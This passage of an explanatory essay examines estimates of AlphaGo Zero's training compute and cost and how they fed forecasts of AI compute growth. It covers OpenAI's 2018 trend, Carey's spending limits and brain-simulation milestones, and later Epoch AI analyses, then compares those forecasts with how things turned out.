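However, the grades apply only if an entry covers all the computing in the training run, which isn't always clear for self-play systems. Epoch AI's table of large training clusters lists AlphaZero with 5,064 processors but only 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The 5,000 TPUs that generated the games could have done that much arithmetic in a few minutes. The listed figure is close to the 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP or so that the network updates alone would need. Self-play in Go took around 5.7 × 10²² FLOP by the method used here. Leaving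 out self-play would reduce AlphaGo Zero's total from 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 6 × 10²⁰, far below the 10²³ FLOP at which Epoch AI classes a model as large-scale.

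## How the figures were used to forecast AI's growth

AlphaGo Zero was the highest point on a chart that many people used to predict the future of AI. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero came at the end of that trend. When OpenAI later added older systems, it found that compute had doubled only about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

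According to OpenAI, the fast growth came mainly from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, so cost would eventually limit it. OpenAI thought this limit was still some way off, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. It warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional hearing that the company expected the growth to continue for another five years.

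### When the money would run out

In July 2018, Carey asked how long anyone could afford the growth in training compute. The calculation starts from Carey's rough cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and assumes that compute doubles every 3.5 months, while the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey assumed that a government might spend at most 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, on one training run, which is roughly the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. For a company, the limit was $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google.

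On these assumptions, the trend reaches the private limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in 5 to 6. Carey predicted only that the trend would have to break by the time it required a $200 billion training run. If new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years, so Carey thought it could last about ten years at most.

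The growth formula contains a mistake. At a 3.5-month doubling time, compute takes 0.969 years to grow tenfold, which means 1.032 tenfold increases a year. To find how fast costs grow, Carey needed to subtract the yearly fall in prices (1/12 or 1/4 of a tenfold step) from 1.032, but subtracted it from 0.969 instead. The two numbers are so close that the mistake hardly matters here:

| | Carey | Corrected |
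|---|---|---|
| Years for the cost to rise tenfold | 1.13–1.39 | 1.05–1.28 |
| Years to reach $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| Years to reach $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |

The mistake would be serious with a slower trend. If compute doubled every ten months, it would take 2.77 years to grow tenfold, and Carey's formula would use 2.77 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when the correct number is 0.36.

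The starting cost also makes little difference. At Carey's rates, raising it from $3 million to $35 million brings the $200 billion date forward by 1.2 to 1.5 years. Even $200,000, the lowest estimate of what the run cost Google, delays the date by about two years. The growth rate matters far more. If compute doubles every six months instead of every 3.5 months, it takes 8 to 12 years to get from $10 million to $200 billion.

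### Brain simulations as milestones

Carey also estimated when the trend would provide enough compute to simulate a human brain from birth to age 18. That much compute might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, if the algorithm learned as efficiently as a person. Estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, simulating 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about 3.5 years.

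However, AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than a person. It played about 2.5 million games before it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which would take a human 285 years at an hour a game. Carey therefore added a second milestone, simulating a brain for roughly 300 years, which the trend would reach 14 months after the first. Carey guessed that AGI could arrive before or after this point.

These dates depend much more on the brain estimates than on AlphaGo Zero's compute. At the lowest estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times the compute needed for an 18-year brain simulation. At the highest, the trend would hit the spending limits long before it reached the compute needed. Replacing Carey's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days with the 3,770 from the operation count brings each milestone forward by one doubling, or about 3.5 months.

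### Good news or bad news for AI progress?

Many people took OpenAI's chart as evidence that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that it could just as easily mean such AI was further away than they had thought. People already knew what AI systems could do in 2018. If those achievements had taken much more compute than anyone realised, then a given amount of compute produced less progress than people had assumed, and the growth in compute behind that progress couldn't last. Garfinkel compared this to drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while progress has stayed steady, and people usually see the rising spending as a bad sign.

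Garfinkel accepted that the data could be a reason to expect AGI sooner if some known amount of compute were nearly enough to build it. Faster growth in compute might then mean reaching that amount in five years instead of ten. But Garfinkel thought it would be very hard to make a convincing case for any such threshold.

A forum post from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, argues against this pessimism. It treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If compute is higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or the systems are more capable. The post concedes that people should mostly lower their opinion of the algorithms, but argues that nobody can measure capability precisely and that compute would soon pass the brain's level anyway. It argues for a lower brain estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second, which puts the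 18-year milestone at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The trend would reach that within a year if it continued, and the post predicts a run of that size within five years even if growth slows.

One commenter replied that people who forecast AI by watching its results, without knowing how fast compute was growing, should still expect AGI later than they had. Another objected to the milestones because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, whereas AI researchers have to search for a good design, which can take more compute than the final training run. That seems like a fair criticism of the 18-year figure, although researchers may search much more efficiently than evolution did.

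### The trend after AlphaGo Zero

Growth fell below the trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. By October 2021, four years after AlphaGo Zero, tenfold yearly growth would have produced training runs 10,000 times as large. The largest known run then, for Microsoft and Nvidia's language model Megatron-Turing NLG, was only about four times as large.

Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had noticed the slowdown that spring. Lyzhov counted about ten doublings in the size of the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, but less than one between 2018 and 2021. Returning to the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of that for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

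Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but which of the two used more depends on which figure for AlphaGo Zero is right. GPT-3 used about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice the 1.6 × 10²³ usually credited to OpenAI's analysis of AlphaGo Zero. The operation count gives AlphaGo Zero about 3.25 × 10²³, 4% more than GPT-3. That difference is far too small to be meaningful, but the higher figure suggests that the largest known runs may not have grown at all in two and a half years, when the trend implied growth of about 550-fold.

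Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before spending reached the limit on private funding. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, thousands of times less than that limit.

### One trend or two?

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) explained the slowdown differently. It used data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and concluded that there had been two separate trends since late 2015. Compute for most systems kept doubling about every six months. A small group of much larger systems, beginning with the original AlphaGo, used about 100 times as much compute but doubled only about every ten months. OpenAI had drawn a single line from ordinary systems in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, one of the much larger ones, which made growth look faster than it was in either group.

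AlphaGo Zero's position in the trend has a large effect on these results, because an unusually large run makes growth look faster near the end of a trend and slower near the beginning. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.0 months for the seven large systems up to AlphaZero and 8.7 months for the 15 from AlphaZero onwards.

Sevilla and colleagues also estimated the trend for only those systems that had set a new record for compute, with and without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. With the two AlphaGo systems included, their text gives a doubling time of one year, but their table gives 8.5 months. The table gives 7.5 months without them. By either figure, including the two systems makes growth look slower, and the trend line fits much better without them (R² rises from 0.66 to 0.93).

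The two-trend explanation fits the data after 2017 better than OpenAI's single line. But Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff that matched, and they said they weren't confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI later left AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of its main trend. It considered them poor examples of modern machine learning because most of their compute went into generating games, and found that they "single-handedly warp the trend". Including them produces a sudden slowdown in 2018, followed by growth of 3.3 times a year.

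*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists the two programs as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times the compute of any earlier model. The next model to use a similar amount, Google's chatbot Meena, came out in 2020.

However, another Epoch AI table gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a figure that almost certainly leaves out self-play. Anyone using that table would think AlphaGo Zero's training compute was fairly ordinary, since the table lists Libratus, a poker program from the same year, at 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

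### What the cost comparisons got wrong

Sevilla and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might have been a "flagship" project that DeepMind was willing to spend far more on than usual. They cited costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II) and $4.6 million for GPT-3, and warned that all three were rough. AlphaGo Zero did use an exceptional amount of compute for its time, but these prices exaggerate how much it stood out. GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or up to twice as much, so it's strange that the estimate for AlphaGo Zero is nearly eight times as high. AlphaGo Zero's compute seems more likely to have cost $2 million to $5 million to rent, which would remove most or all of the gap.

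The AlphaStar figure is doubtful too. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimated that an outsider could repeat AlphaStar's training for about $3.2 million:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8 ≈ $3.2 million

Even this estimate is probably too high because, like Dan Huang's, it applies the price of a four-chip board to each chip. At $2 a chip, the total is about $810,000. Lyzhov made a similar mistake when estimating AlphaStar's compute, and a commenter on Lyzhov's post corrected the figure from 2 × 10²³ FLOP to 6 × 10²².

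Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) used more consistent prices. Dewey put the cost of GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar in the low millions of dollars each, at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. That price implies $1.6 million to $3.3 million for AlphaGo Zero, depending on the compute figure. A cost of $35 million would mean that AlphaGo Zero got only about a tenth as much compute per dollar as GPT-3. Dewey then considered budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and prices of 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over the following 20 to 50 years. Together these give training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP, a range so wide that AlphaGo Zero's exact cost makes almost no difference.

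Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million to train. The figure is an amortised cost based on average GPU prices rather than TPU prices. By this estimate, AlphaGo Zero cost about 5,000 times the average for its date, and no other system cost more for about four years.

The study's forecast also depends heavily on the growth rate. Starting from the most expensive run of 2022, at $3.27 million, Epoch AI projected when a single run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP. The growth rate for all systems gives 2032, while the rate for large systems gives 2047. The second rate is lower partly because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master came early in the data. AlphaGo Zero had the opposite effect on OpenAI's trend, making it too steep. Epoch AI's best guess, after adjustments that relied partly on intuition, was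 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later gave better estimates of TPU costs. It estimated that a first-generation TPU cost Google about $5,500, or $11,000 with its share of the server and network. At $11,000 each, the 2,000 TPUs that Aja Huang reportedly mentioned would have cost $22 million, somewhat less than the $25 million and $35 million that different press reports attributed to Hassabis.

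Cottier and colleagues calculate a training run's hardware cost as the value the hardware loses during the run. By mid-2017, first-generation TPUs would have lost about half their original value, and they would lose another 3.5% of the remainder over 40 days. For 2,000 chips, that comes to about $390,000, excluding electricity. They consider such estimates for TPUs accurate only within about a factor of five, but even the top of that range is about $2 million.

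### How the forecasts turned out

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The most expensive run in their data was for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. It cost $40 million, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. At that rate of growth, a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027 and would reach Carey's $200 billion around the end of 2032.

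Compute has also grown more slowly than OpenAI's trend. In *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. For the largest language models, it estimates growth of about five times a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is 1,500 to 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero's total, or one doubling every eight to nine months. The twofold disagreement over AlphaGo Zero's compute changes this doubling time by less than a month.

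| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018 | Tenfold yearly growth for five years, or 100,000-fold | GPT-4 used roughly 60 to 120 times AlphaGo Zero's compute |
| Carey, 2018, if the trend lasted | Compute for an 18-year brain simulation by early 2022 | Grok 4 came close in 2025, with 5.8 million petaflop/s-days |
| Carey, 2018, if the trend lasted | A $200 billion run by 2023 or 2024 | GPT-4 cost about $40 million |
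| *On AI and Compute*, 2019, if the trend lasted | A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2019, for about $700 million | GPT-4 used about twice that compute in 2022, for about $40 million |

In the last row, an inflated cost for AlphaGo Zero did affect a forecast. The post multiplied a starting cost of about $10 million by 100 and allowed for slightly cheaper hardware. GPT-4 finished training nearly three years later than the predicted run, but hardware improvements over that time explain only a small part of the difference in price between the two.

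The limits on spending have also moved. Carey set the private limit at $20 billion because the largest technology companies spent roughly that much on research in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared to $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals cover everything the companies use computers for, including serving customers, so they don't show what any single training run cost. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) considered it unclear whether compute could keep growing at its recent rate through 2030.
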